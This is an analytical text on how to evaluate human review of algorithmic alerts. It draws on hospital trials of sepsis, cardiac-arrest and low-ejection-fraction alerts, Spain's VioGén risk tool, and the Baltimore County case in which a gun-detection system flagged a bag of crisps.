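Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomised hospital units instead of patients in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*. CONCERN uses nurses' records to estimate how likely a patient is to get worse. It looks for patterns such as the extra measurements and notes that nurses tend to record when they are worried about a patient. For a year, 37 units at two American health systems used it and 37 did not. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays, and the final report appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025.

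Staff saw a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name. Double-clicking it opened a screen with the factors behind the score. CONCERN was therefore an unexplained alert only for staff who didn't open that screen, and the trial did not compare them with staff who did. Doctors could also learn from the icon that the nurses were worried. Rossetti says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that making nurses' instincts visible to the entire team leads to faster treatment.

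At any given moment, the risk of death was 35.6% lower in units with CONCERN (hazard ratio 0.644). Patients in those units were also 24.9% more likely to have an unplanned transfer to intensive care, which is consistent with staff acting sooner.

The extra transfers could also have lowered the count of deaths without saving anyone, because the analysis followed each patient only until the first serious event. If a patient moved unexpectedly to intensive care and then died there, the death was not counted. The true reduction in deaths may therefore be smaller than 35.6%, but the extra transfers are unlikely to explain the whole difference. There were 181 deaths with CONCERN, about 133 fewer than expected from the rate in the other units, and only about 58 extra transfers.

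A trial in a Thai emergency department measured how quickly 574 patients with sepsis received antibiotics. On some shifts, staff could see a machine learning model's alerts on a shared display, and on others they had conventional scoring rules. Taj and colleagues report that 68.4% of patients received antibiotics within an hour on shifts with the model's alerts, compared with 60.1% on the others. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, the median times to antibiotics, 46 and 50 minutes, did not differ significantly.

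The evidence for even this small improvement is fairly weak. Treating all 574 patients as independent gives the published P value of 0.04, but patients on the same shift share the same staff and queue. Allowing for this could easily make the difference non-significant. The comparison also includes only patients who had sepsis, so it can't show how many others received antibiotics they didn't need.

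### Grouping patients by how staff responded

Without randomisation, researchers often compare patients whose alerts staff acted on with patients whose alerts staff did not act on. The two groups usually differ in other ways, so a difference in their outcomes may not show the benefit of acting on an alert.

Comparing only the patients who take a screening test with a control group can be misleading. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports that in an English trial of screening for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, doctors diagnosed it or a related condition in 5.63% of high-risk patients in the screening group and 4.93% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Among high-risk patients in the screening group who took the test, the figure was 9.41%. That is nearly double the control group's rate, but patients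 who come in for a test may be more worried or have more symptoms, and the comparison leaves out everyone who stayed at home.

The best-known study of TREWS, a sepsis alert, compared patients by whether a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. According to Taj and colleagues, TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the researchers analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for other differences, patients whose alerts were confirmed within three hours had a risk of dying in hospital 3.3 percentage points lower (18.7% in relative terms) than the others. Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues report in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) that antibiotics also came about 1.8 hours sooner when clinicians addressed alerts promptly.

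Patients in this comparison did better when clinicians responded quickly to the alert. Every patient had an alert, so the comparison cannot show whether patients do better with TREWS than without it. Taj and colleagues rate the risk of bias as serious, because a quick response may depend on how clear the diagnosis is, how ill the patient is and how many staff are on duty. Clinicians might quickly confirm the alert for a patient with a high fever and an obvious infection, but they might also have given that patient the right treatment without TREWS.

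*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) relied even more directly on staff responses. The researchers studied DeepCARS, which predicts cardiac arrest from four vital signs, at a Korean university hospital. Of 35,627 admissions, 2,906 set off an alert. The researchers classed these patients as "AI-guided" if staff reassessed or treated them within 24 hours, and as "usual care" if not. Cardiac arrests occurred in 15 of 1,409 AI-guided patients (1.06%) and 31 of 1,497 usual-care patients (2.07%).

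**Urgency** can hide a benefit. Suppose a treatment halves the risk of death, and staff give it only to patients whose risk is 20%, not to those whose risk is 5%. Then 10% of the treated patients die and 5% of the untreated ones, so an effective treatment looks harmful. In the Korean study, patients who got a response had somewhat worse vital signs when the alert fired, which might have hidden part of any benefit. But those who got no response were older and had been in worse condition at admission, which could have made the response look better than it was. The researchers adjusted for condition at admission but not at the time of the alert, and they had no data on patients' other illnesses.

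Differences in **staffing** can make alerts look more beneficial than they are. The hospital's emergency team worked only from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. on working days, and many usual-care patients were admitted outside those hours, when few staff were available. These patients may be more likely to have a cardiac arrest because fewer people are watching them, regardless of how anyone responds to the alert.

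**Survival until treatment** can also make responding to alerts look more effective than it is, because a patient who has a cardiac arrest before anyone responds is counted in the group without a response. Suppose 1,000 patients have alerts and 40 of them will have a cardiac arrest whatever anyone does, 20 of them in the first 12 hours. At 12 hours, staff examine half of the 980 patients who haven't had an arrest. Of these 490 patients, 10 (2%) later have one. Of the other 510, 30 (5.9%) have one, because this group includes all 20 early arrests. The examination seems to cut the risk by about two thirds, although it has no effect.

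In the Korean study, the difference would disappear if about 15 of the 31 arrests in the usual-care group happened before staff could respond. In their survival curves, Park and colleagues also measured time from the response for one group and from the alert for the other, which leaves out the hours the first group had already survived before the response. The curves separated early, which would happen if prompt treatment worked or if the early arrests were all in one group. This bias is probably weaker in the TREWS comparison, because far fewer patients die within three hours of an alert than within 24.

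Park and colleagues found that bad outcomes were ten times as common when staff responded after 20 to 24 hours as when they responded within four. The delay may not have caused these outcomes, since staff who have not responded for 20 hours may finally do so because the patient is getting worse.

Statistical adjustment only partly solves these problems. Park and colleagues calculated that an unmeasured difference between the groups would have to be strongly linked to both the response and cardiac arrest to explain their whole result. That calculation does not cover the bias from early arrests, which comes from how the researchers defined the groups. Starting follow-up at the same point for every patient and excluding those who have already had an arrest would remove this bias, but not the effects of urgency or staffing.

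### Comparing hospitals before and after

Kim and colleagues tested DeepCARS at three smaller Korean hospitals that had no emergency response team. The hospitals switched it on at different times, and the researchers compared 70,933 admissions before the switch with 93,828 after it. They grouped patients only by date of admission, so a slow response or an early arrest could not change a patient's group.

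After adjustment for age, illness and other factors, cardiac arrests on the wards were 21% less common after the switch (rate ratio 0.79, interval 0.65 to 0.96), and deaths in hospital were 15% less common (0.85, interval 0.79 to 0.90).

The weakness of this design is that other things change over time too. The main analysis did not adjust for calendar year because the period when some hospitals had the system and others did not was short. At one hospital, nearly all the later admissions fell during a national disruption of health care in 2024. When the researchers matched patients from the same hospital and year, deaths were still less common (0.71, interval 0.57 to 0.89), but the result for cardiac arrests became too imprecise to be informative (0.73, interval 0.40 to 1.32).

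The alerts also seem too few to explain the whole reduction. A 15% reduction means about 173 fewer deaths than expected, but only 1,240 of the later admissions set off an alert. If the alerts caused the whole reduction, one in seven must have prevented a death, about twice the rate among high-risk patients in the ECG trial. Staff could also see scores below the alert threshold and may have acted on them, but it seems more likely that something else in the hospitals was improving at the same time.

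For cardiac arrests, the same calculation gives about one fewer arrest for every 43 alerts, which is easier to believe. However, the rate of arrests that ended in death or severe brain damage was about nine per 10,000 admissions in both periods, so the whole reduction was in arrests from which patients recovered well. Kim and colleagues suggest that the system may have prevented the more reversible cases but not the more severe ones.

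The researchers did not record how staff responded to alerts. Patients who had alerts seemed to receive critical care and stronger antibiotics sooner, but neither difference was statistically significant. Several researchers in both Korean studies work for VUNO, which makes DeepCARS.

Combining many such studies doesn't remove their biases. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* pooled 36 studies of automated sepsis alerts and estimated that the alerts reduce deaths by 29%. Only six of the studies were randomised trials, and the analysis used the results of the other 30 as its starting point. If hospitals tend to improve their sepsis care in other ways when they introduce alerts, the pooled estimate will include the effects of those improvements.

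### Why a successful trial does not show that review works

Even a large, well-run trial of the whole system cannot show that the people who review alerts remove the classifier's errors. Suppose that in the example of 100,000 cases, acting on a risky case prevents a death one time in ten, and that nobody would act without an alert. A reviewer who confirms every alert then prevents 80 deaths, while the original reviewer, who confirms 90% of true alerts and 30% of false ones, prevents 72. A trial that counted only deaths would favour the reviewer who confirms every alert, because it would not count the 3,465 additional false alerts she acts on.

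The ECG trial has this limitation. Deaths could have fallen because doctors examined each high-risk patient and acted only when they found something wrong, or because they increased care for everyone the model flagged.

In a 2020 study that Taj and colleagues include, nurses at a remote centre reviewed hourly risk scores for 19 American hospitals and contacted the hospital's response team if they were concerned. Deaths within 30 days of an alert were 16% less common than at hospitals that had not yet joined the programme. The nurses may have stopped many false alerts, but the comparison hospitals had neither the alerts nor the nurses, so the study cannot separate the effect of the review from that of the alerts. Kim and colleagues note that the programme also increased the number of staff on response teams.

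The hospital trial of weak hearts comes closer to measuring how well doctors review alerts, because it recorded what they did with each high-risk patient. In the alert group, doctors sent 231 of the 629 high-risk patients for an echocardiogram, and 79 of those had a low ejection fraction. The other 398 had no echocardiogram, so nobody knows how many true alerts the doctors dismissed.

Different trial groups could answer these questions:

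| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| No alerts v alerts with a reviewer | The effect of the whole system |
| Action on every alert v alerts with a reviewer | Errors that the reviewer removes, and true alerts that she wrongly dismisses |
| The same number of alerts on randomly chosen patients v real alerts, both with a reviewer | Whether the classifier's accuracy matters, or any prompt to look again would help |

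The second comparison tests human review. Researchers would have to count needless actions as well as missed cases, and apply the same reference standard to both groups. The comparison would be fairly easy for weak hearts, since every high-risk patient in one group could have an echocardiogram. It would be much harder to justify in child protection, where acting on every alert would send caseworkers to many families who had done nothing wrong. Sampling the alerts that reviewers had dismissed would disturb far fewer families.

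## Logs, surveys and interviews on whether people act on alerts

If patients in a trial do no better with alerts, the reason may be that staff never read them. Hospital software often records when an alert appeared, who opened it and what that person ordered next, so researchers can use its logs to find the step at which alerts stopped having an effect. The logs rarely record why somebody ignored an alert, so researchers have to ask the staff.

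### Five measures of adoption

Organisations use at least five measures of adoption, and each needs its own denominator. The counts in the table are invented. In it, the example classifier's 5,750 alerts go to hospital staff.

| Measure | What somebody did | Share of | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | Nothing yet, but the alert reached a person responsible for the case | Alerts raised | 5,500 of 5,750 (96%) |
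| Opened | Opened the message or the report behind it | Alerts delivered | 3,300 of 5,500 (60%) |
| Acknowledged | Clicked to confirm having seen it | Alerts delivered | 2,750 of 5,500 (50%) |
| Acted on in time | Took the suggested action within a set period | Alerts delivered | 1,650 of 5,500 (30%) |
| Overridden with a reason | Declined the action and recorded why | Delivered alerts not acted on in time | 770 of 3,850 (20%) |

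The hospital could truthfully say that staff acted on 30% of delivered alerts or, if everyone who acted had also acknowledged the alert, on 60% of acknowledged alerts (1,650 of 2,750). The last row shows 3,080 alerts with neither a timely action nor a reason, and nobody can tell from the log whether staff considered them.

People can also act on an alert without opening the report behind it. In EAGLE, the American trial of an alert for weak hearts, *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* found that clinicians rarely opened the report behind the alert email, yet about half of the flagged patients had the suggested echocardiogram. A count of opened reports would have made adoption look close to zero.

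Similarly, a low acknowledgement rate doesn't prove that staff did nothing. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023. The other 87% would include any alerts that nurses never looked at, but also any that they responded to by checking on the patient without clicking the button.

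A longer time limit for responding to an alert also counts more actions that would have happened anyway. The TREWS study counted a sepsis alert as confirmed promptly if a clinician responded within three hours. The EAGLE trial allowed three months for an echocardiogram, according to AuntMinnie's *AI recommendations lead to more diagnoses of low LVEF*. In EAGLE's control group, 38% of high-risk patients had an echocardiogram without any alert. So although clinicians appeared to follow about half of the alerts, the alerts led to only about 12 more echocardiograms for every 100 flagged patients.

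Even specialists mix up denominators. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among flagged patients who had a scan, the PPV of the alerts was about 19.5% in EAGLE and 34.2% in the Taiwanese hospital trial. But 19.5% is the share of all flagged patients in EAGLE's alert group who received a diagnosis, and only half of those patients had a scan. Among those who did, the PPV was about 39%, which is higher than the hospital trial's 34.2%.

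### What a follow rate hides

The follow rate is the share of delivered alerts that people act on. A high rate may mean the alerts are good and staff have learned to trust them, or that staff approve everything without looking. Suppose two teams each receive all 5,750 alerts and each follow about 60% of them.

| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts followed | 760 of 800 (95%) | 480 of 800 (60%) |
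| False alerts followed | 2,673 of 4,950 (54%) | 2,970 of 4,950 (60%) |
| All alerts followed | 3,433 (59.7%) | 3,450 (60%) |
| Share of followed alerts that are true | 22.1% | 13.9% |

The second team does no better than if it had chosen the same number of alerts at random. It dismisses 320 true alerts, eight times as many as the first team, and also acts on more false ones. The follow rates alone would make the teams look equally good, so an organisation should report the rates for true and false alerts separately.

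The three rates are linked. With t and f again standing for the shares of true and false alerts that people follow:

follow rate = PPV × t + (1 − PPV) × f

An organisation that knows only its PPV and its follow rate can still put limits on the share of false alerts its staff follow. Suppose staff follow 95% of alerts. If the PPV is 13.9%, they must be following at least 94% of the false alerts, even if they follow every true one. If the PPV is 94.1%, as it was for the same classifier at a prevalence of 50%, they could be following anywhere from 15% to 100% of the false alerts. A follow rate of 95% is therefore strong evidence of automatic approval when most alerts are false, but almost no evidence of it when most are true.

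Calculating t and f exactly requires finding out which of the dismissed alerts were true. Logs and most studies of adoption don't contain that information.

### High and low adopters in EAGLE

The best-known adoption study, *Clinician Adoption of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm* (Rushlow, Croghan and colleagues, 2022), analyzed EAGLE's alert group. It divided 165 clinicians by how often they ordered an echocardiogram after an alert. The 41 "high adopters" did so at least 64.3% of the time, according to Cardiovascular Business, and the other 124 were "low adopters".

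High adopters found a low ejection fraction in 33.9% of their flagged patients, and low adopters in 16.9%. The two groups ordered scans at similar rates for unflagged patients, so high adopters were not simply more inclined to order scans in general. Mayo Clinic, which ran the trial and holds a patent on the technology, announced that high adopters were twice as likely to make the diagnosis.

The published odds ratio is 1.62 (with an interval from 1.21 to 2.17), lower than the 2.5 given by the two percentages alone, probably because the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. An odds ratio of 1.62 applied to the low adopters' 16.9% implies a rate of about 25% for high adopters, which is well short of double.

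The comparison is also partly circular. The diagnosis requires an echocardiogram, and the researchers sorted clinicians by how often they ordered one. High adopters would therefore have found more weak hearts even if the alerts were no better than random.

Circularity can't explain the whole difference in diagnoses, because high adopters ordered only 35% more scans for their flagged patients. Twice as many diagnoses from 35% more scans would mean that each scan was about one and a half times as likely to find the condition. Rushlow and colleagues take this as a sign that high adopters weren't ordering scans indiscriminately. That seems right, but low adopters wouldn't necessarily get the same results by ordering more.

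One reason for doubt is that each clinician received few alerts. About 6% of the 11,573 patients had a positive result, or roughly four patients per clinician. If every clinician had exactly four alerts and a 50% chance of ordering a scan after each one, about 31% would order three or four scans by chance alone and count as high adopters. The real share was 25%. This is only a rough check because the actual number of alerts varied, but a clinician's label may depend heavily on which patients happened to come in that winter.

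Differences between patients could also explain the better results per scan. A clinician whose flagged patients were all breathless, with swollen ankles, would probably have ordered a scan for each of them even without an alert. She would then count as a high adopter with a high rate of diagnoses per scan. A colleague whose flagged patients all felt well might have scanned only one and found nothing.

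Some differences between the groups look systematic. High adopters were more often nurse practitioners or physician assistants than doctors, and more often worked in family medicine than in internal medicine. Their patients tended to have less complicated health problems. Mayo Clinic reports that the clinicians' age, gender, years of experience and number of patients made no significant difference.

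Rushlow, who led the study, concluded that AI systems should fit better into clinicians' work. That may be true, but clinicians also have better reasons to decline a scan when a patient is complicated. An echocardiogram is of little use to someone about to die of liver disease. A low follow rate among doctors with very sick patients could therefore reflect good judgement. The analysis can't rule this out, because nobody scanned the patients whose alerts those doctors declined.

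### What EAGLE's clinicians said

Researchers also interviewed 29 of the clinicians, mostly in groups, between December 2019 and February 2020. They recruited from the five care teams that had followed the alerts most often and the five that had followed them least. Neither the interviewers nor the clinicians knew which teams had followed the alerts most, so no clinician had to justify a low rate.

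*Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* found no prominent differences in what the two sets of teams discussed. Clinicians in both understood the tool's purpose and had polarised opinions about its value. This doesn't show that attitudes have no effect on behaviour, because 29 people in group discussions are too few to detect anything but a large difference, and the researchers were looking for themes, not counting how often each person held a view. Still, the interviews don't support the idea that low-adherence teams simply distrusted AI.

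The clinicians' complaints were mostly practical. The email arrived outside the patient's record and usually not during an appointment, so acting on it could mean an extra half-hour phone call to someone who wasn't expecting one. The email went to the primary care clinician even if a hospital doctor had ordered the electrocardiogram, and some clinicians weren't sure whose job it was to respond. One pointed out that a scan costs several thousand dollars. Others worried about telling a patient that a computer had flagged possible heart failure, or about the patient asking why the doctor hadn't noticed it first.

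The reminder emails irritated the clinicians, who lost track of which alerts they had already dealt with. The review *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reports that the emails came weekly. Reminders also make adoption harder to measure, because a clinician may order a scan just to stop the emails.

A log that records only whether a scan took place would count all of these people as not following the alert: the clinician who knew that her patient's cirrhosis mattered more, the one who thought the cardiologist was handling it, and the one who never found time for the phone call. Only the first had judged the alert on its merits. Better training might not help the other two, but sending the alert during an appointment to whoever ordered the test might.

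Asking staff to record a reason for each override, as EAGLE did, can separate some of these cases. But staff may click through a required reason without considering it. If most overrides carry the first reason on the list, the choices probably reflect the order of the list more than why staff overrode the alerts.

### AIM ECG-AI

A later trial, AIM ECG-AI, could have answered some questions that EAGLE left open. It randomised groups of clinicians at several American health systems, including Mayo Clinic and Duke, and put the classifier's result behind a link in the patient's record instead of sending it by email. The researchers planned to combine clinician surveys, software logs and patients' medical records, which could have let them compare what clinicians said about the tool with whether they opened it and what they ordered afterwards.

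The trial ran from June 2024 to May 2025, according to the copy of its registry entry on Syfrah. Another copy, Anumana's *A Multicenter Pragmatic Implementation Study of ECG-AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Software*, lists it as terminated, with 11,610 patients. In that copy, Anumana, which sponsored the trial, gives no reason for the termination. The published plan was to study more than 32,000 clinical encounters. One patient can have several encounters, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the trial probably fell well short of its target.

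Ahmed and colleagues found no results from the trial when they updated their search on 20 September 2026. They describe it as ongoing, which contradicts the registry. A trial can stop early for reasons unrelated to whether its software works, such as lack of funding or slow recruitment. Even so, pooled results on these alerts currently leave out a large trial, and nobody outside it knows in which direction its data would have shifted them.

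### Override rates in public agencies

Figures on overrides in government are scarcer, and the most quoted one is old. It concerns VioGén, the system that Spain's police have used since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. Officers fill in a questionnaire, and a formula turns the answers into a risk level. That level determines how much protection the woman gets. By January 2025 the system had produced more than 7.1 million assessments and had 31,352 police users, according to the current rules for its use, the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025). AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that the person then in charge of VioGén called it a "simple algorithm" but declined to share the exact formula, so the system is opaque because its formula is secret.

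Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) states that officers leave the risk level unchanged 95% of the time. Eticas, which audits algorithms, takes the figure from a 2014 study, and AlgorithmWatch also traces it to a study from that year. In 2024, officials again gave a figure of about 95%, this time to the New York Times, whose investigation The Star published as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The officials may have had newer data or been repeating the old number. Spain revised the police protocol in 2016 and 2019 and introduced VioGén-2, a new version of the system, in June 2025, so the 2014 figure is a poor guide to what officers do now.

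*Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, coordinated by Martínez Garay (2025), assesses VioGén and two other Spanish tools in detail. Her team finished the assessment in November 2022 and added only scattered updates before publication, so it can't show how officers use VioGén-2.

Eticas concludes from the 95% that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation and are "delegating their agency onto the system". That may be right, but officers who checked every case carefully and usually agreed with the formula would produce the same rate. Eticas also cites a suggestion that officers question the score less when they are busy. That would be better evidence of automatic approval, because a heavier workload doesn't make the formula more accurate.

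What an override rate measures also depends on which overrides the rules allow. AlgorithmWatch says that officers using VioGén can raise the risk level if they see a higher risk, and doesn't mention lowering it. If they can only raise it, an officer who thinks a level is too high can't record her disagreement, and she appears in the log as agreeing. VioGén's override rate would then measure how often officers think the formula has underestimated a danger, and would give no information about false alarms.

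The Star reports, from Interior Ministry data, that 14% of women whom the algorithm rated at low risk later reported being harmed again, as did 8% of those rated at negligible risk. If officers change 5% of low ratings, they raise at most 5 in every 100, so they can't be catching most of the 14 in every 100 who report further harm by overriding the score. This doesn't prove that officers rely too much on the score, because some harm is expected even at low risk, and nobody has shown how many of the 14 cases contained evidence that should have changed an officer's mind.

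*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by De-Arteaga and colleagues, studied call workers at Allegheny County's child-protection hotline. A technical fault had miscalculated some of the inputs to the hotline's risk-scoring tool, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. The researchers recalculated the correct scores and compared how workers responded to right and wrong ones. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score on their screen was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

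This is one of the few field studies to report separately what people do with wrong scores, and its result is more encouraging than those of many laboratory experiments. The workers had useful evidence from the caller and the county's records. But the wrong scores in this study were miscalculations, which are likely to clash with the record in front of the worker. When the tool works as designed and still gives a high score to a family that poses no danger, the record may well look alarming to the worker too. The study therefore shows that people can catch a malfunction, but not how well they catch the model's ordinary errors.

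### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is a decline in people's response to alerts after they have received many, particularly false or useless ones. The 13% acknowledgement rate for Epic's sepsis alerts is a common illustration, and *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes it to alert fatigue and the burden on staff as much as to the model's failures. But a single year's figure can't show a decline, and staff at that health system may have ignored the alerts from the first day. The rate is close to the 12% PPV that researchers measured in Michigan, but this isn't reassuring, since nothing suggests that the alerts staff acknowledged were the true ones.

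People may follow fewer alerts over time because they learn how often the alerts are true. Suppose a nurse initially expects half of all alerts to be true, and holds this belief about as firmly as if she had already seen five true alerts and five false ones. She responds whenever she thinks the chance of danger is above 20%. The real PPV is 13.9%, so about seven of her first 50 alerts are true. Her estimate is now (5 + 7) ÷ (10 + 50), or 20%, and she stops responding. Her follow rate falls from 100% to zero without any fatigue or carelessness, because with no reasons on the screen and no other evidence, she can't tell which alerts are more likely to be true.

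A clinician who stops examining the patients a model flags also stops learning how accurate its alerts are. If the hospital installs a better model the next month, she won't know that its alerts are more accurate unless someone tells her the new positive predictive value (PPV) and she believes it.

Real people may stop acting on alerts much sooner. One clinician in EAGLE received alerts about patients with known heart disease and said that after the first couple, "I started almost disregarding". Two disappointing alerts are weak evidence that a classifier is inaccurate. Even with about 39% of EAGLE's scans confirming the condition, a clinician's first two scans would both come back normal 37% of the time. Her complaint was also more about usefulness than accuracy. An alert about a patient whose weak heart is already in the record may be correct and still waste her time, so an organisation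 that counts only false alerts will underestimate how many useless ones its staff receive.

The number of alerts is another possible cause. A nurse with 40 alerts in a shift may have time for only ten, however much she trusts them. A hospital could test which cause applies by splitting the same alerts between twice as many nurses. If volume is the problem, each nurse should act on a larger share. If the nurses have learned that most alerts are false, splitting them will only slow the decline in responses, and preventing it will require a higher PPV.

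The follow rate can fall for reasons other than fatigue. A new screening tool finds people who have been ill for years without a diagnosis. Once doctors have diagnosed this backlog, the remaining alerts are less likely to reveal anything new, and staff who follow fewer of them may be responding sensibly. Changes in staff or patients can also lower the follow rate.

Fatigue can also do serious damage without changing the figures managers tend to watch. Suppose the reviewer in the running example at first confirms 90% of true alerts and 30% of false ones, and a year later confirms half as many of each.

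| | At the start | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts confirmed | 720 of 800 | 360 of 800 |
| False alerts confirmed | 1,485 of 4,950 | about 743 of 4,950 |
| Follow rate | 38.3% | 19.2% |
| PPV of confirmed alerts | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Sensitivity after review | 72% | 36% |

The proportion of her confirmed alerts that are true is still a third, so anyone who checks only those will think her judgement is as good as before. Her follow rate has halved, but a manager might welcome that as a sign that she has become more selective. The 360 people she no longer helps all had alerts that she dismissed.

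## Case reports and developers' own figures

A case report reconstructs one event, such as a false alert that ended with police pointing guns at a schoolboy. It can prove that a failure is possible and often show at which step it happened, but it can't show how common the failure is. Suppose newspapers report one such incident in each of two school districts, and staff dealt with 200 false alerts in the first district and 20,000 in the second. A false alert was far less likely to end this way in the second district, but the two stories look the same. Journalists are also much more likely to hear about a false alert that brings armed police than about one that staff cancel.

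### How a cancelled alert brought the police

Since 2023, Baltimore County, Maryland, has used Omnilert, a program that searches images from school security cameras for guns. Under the procedure in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in the district's safety department immediately validate or cancel each alert and notify the police only if they validate it. Principals and some other staff receive the same notifications, but only for information.

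On 20 October 2025, the program flagged a pupil outside Kenwood High School. According to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, Omnilert's monitoring team looked at the image, thought it showed a gun and forwarded it to the district. The table follows the district's timeline, except for the dispatch time, which comes from a lawsuit the pupils filed in November 2026, as reported in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

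| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The alert reaches the district |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | The police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

Officers pointed their guns at Taki Allen, a 16-year-old waiting for a lift home after football practice, then handcuffed and searched him and found a bag of crisps. According to the lawsuit, they also handcuffed and searched the three friends with him.

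There is strong evidence that staff cancelled the alert before the search. If they had cancelled it only afterwards, the case would be an example of slow review. The district gives the times above, and Omnilert said within days that staff had resolved the alert "within moments". The pupils are suing both, but Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, a summary of the complaint by one of the organisations representing the pupils, also puts the cancellation within two minutes of the alert. The complaint may have taken its times from the district, so these accounts may not be fully independent. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated separately and also concluded that the principal had called about an alert that staff had already cancelled. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* could give the impression that the cancellation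 came after the search, because it describes the search first and then says that the safety department cancelled the alert after confirming there was no weapon.

The Baltimore Banner reports the Inspector General's account of how the principal missed the cancellation. She opened a link in a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the pupil's hand. Someone zooming in on a phone could easily overlook a second text message. She noticed the cancellation only after speaking to the police.

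In the complaint's less favorable account, she opened the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation and sent a screenshot to the school's police officer. The cancellation message should have been on her phone by then, so zooming in would not fully explain why she missed it. The two accounts suggest different remedies. A better app might help someone who misses a message while studying an image, but someone who opens an old alert needs to see that it is no longer active.

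In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, the pupils' lawyer said that the principal had overridden the cancellation. If she didn't know about the cancellation, she didn't override it, and a log of overrides would not include the most harmful decision that evening. The district's account of her conduct changed. A spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the school's police officer, then said that principals are expected to deal directly with the central safety staff.

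The police department also had the information, since ten of the 15 people who received the alert worked there and one of the three who cancelled it was a police sergeant. Omnilert says everyone who received the alert also received notice of the cancellation. But the officers heading to the school were responding to a phone call, and nothing in the timeline suggests that anyone checked the call against the alert system.

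### What the case adds to the arithmetic of review

As supporters of human review would hope, the district's reviewers rejected a false alert within two minutes, even though the vendor's team had just approved it. The district's staff may have noticed the mistake because they had received a short video as well as the still image.

The reviewers also managed this without an explanation from the software. Others later gave conflicting explanations. Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way Allen held it, while the Inspector General concluded that the program had responded to the position and angle of his hand and not to the bag. The reviewers didn't need to know what had triggered the alert, because they could look at the picture. Reviewing a sepsis alert is much harder, because the nurse often has no direct way to see whether the patient has the condition.

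Review failed in this case because the alert had a second route to the police. The share of false alerts that a reviewer confirms, called f in the earlier formulas, leaves this out. If g is the share of dismissed alerts that somebody acts on anyway, then:

share of false alerts acted on = f + (1 − f) × g

In the example of 100,000 cases, the reviewer confirms 1,485 false alerts and dismisses 3,465. If people still act on 1% of the dismissed alerts, that adds only about 35 needless actions. But if a better reviewer confirmed only 1% of the false alerts, or about 50, people acting on dismissed alerts at the same rate would add about 49 needless actions, nearly doubling the total. An organisation with excellent reviewers therefore has the most to gain from ensuring that everyone learns when an alert is cancelled.

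A second route can also lead someone to act on a true alert that a reviewer dismissed. A principal who believes she is looking at a gun has an obvious reason to call the police. In the example, though, the original reviewer dismisses only 80 true alerts, so acting on 1% of them would help about one person.

The Inspector General recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train senior staff and police twice a year. Training is the least convincing of these remedies. The district said it had trained principals before switching the system on, but it could not produce attendance records, so nobody can tell whether the principal had forgotten her training or never had any. The Lawyers' Committee proposes that the police dispatch system log cancellations automatically and that dispatchers check an alert's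 status before sending anyone. This would have worked at Kenwood even if the principal had never looked at her messages, provided the dispatcher knew the call had begun with an Omnilert alert.

### Whether the software was biased

Allen is Black, and his grandfather suspects this is why the program flagged him. The Inspector General found no bias. According to The Baltimore Banner, the reasoning was that the software looks at objects and does not consider race or gender.

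A program that never receives a pupil's race can still make more mistakes with some skin tones, or in schools with poor lighting. A single case can't show whether it does, because that requires comparing the rate of false alerts between groups of pupils. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white pupils. No audit of the software could answer that question, because it concerns the principal's decision.

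### The counts behind the case

The Inspector General's report also states that Omnilert had sent the district's staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police. These figures are more useful than the single case for judging the system as a whole. According to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*, the plaintiffs interpret them as a finding that more than 99% of alerts were false positives.

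The two statements differ slightly. A camera that flags a police officer's pistol has correctly detected a gun, but nobody needs to call the police, so the PPV for guns could be higher than 1%. The PPV for dangers that need a police response could be lower, because staff may sometimes have called the police about something harmless. Even so, the count shows that most alerts led to nothing, and that sending the police to every alert would mean at least 99 needless visits for each useful one.

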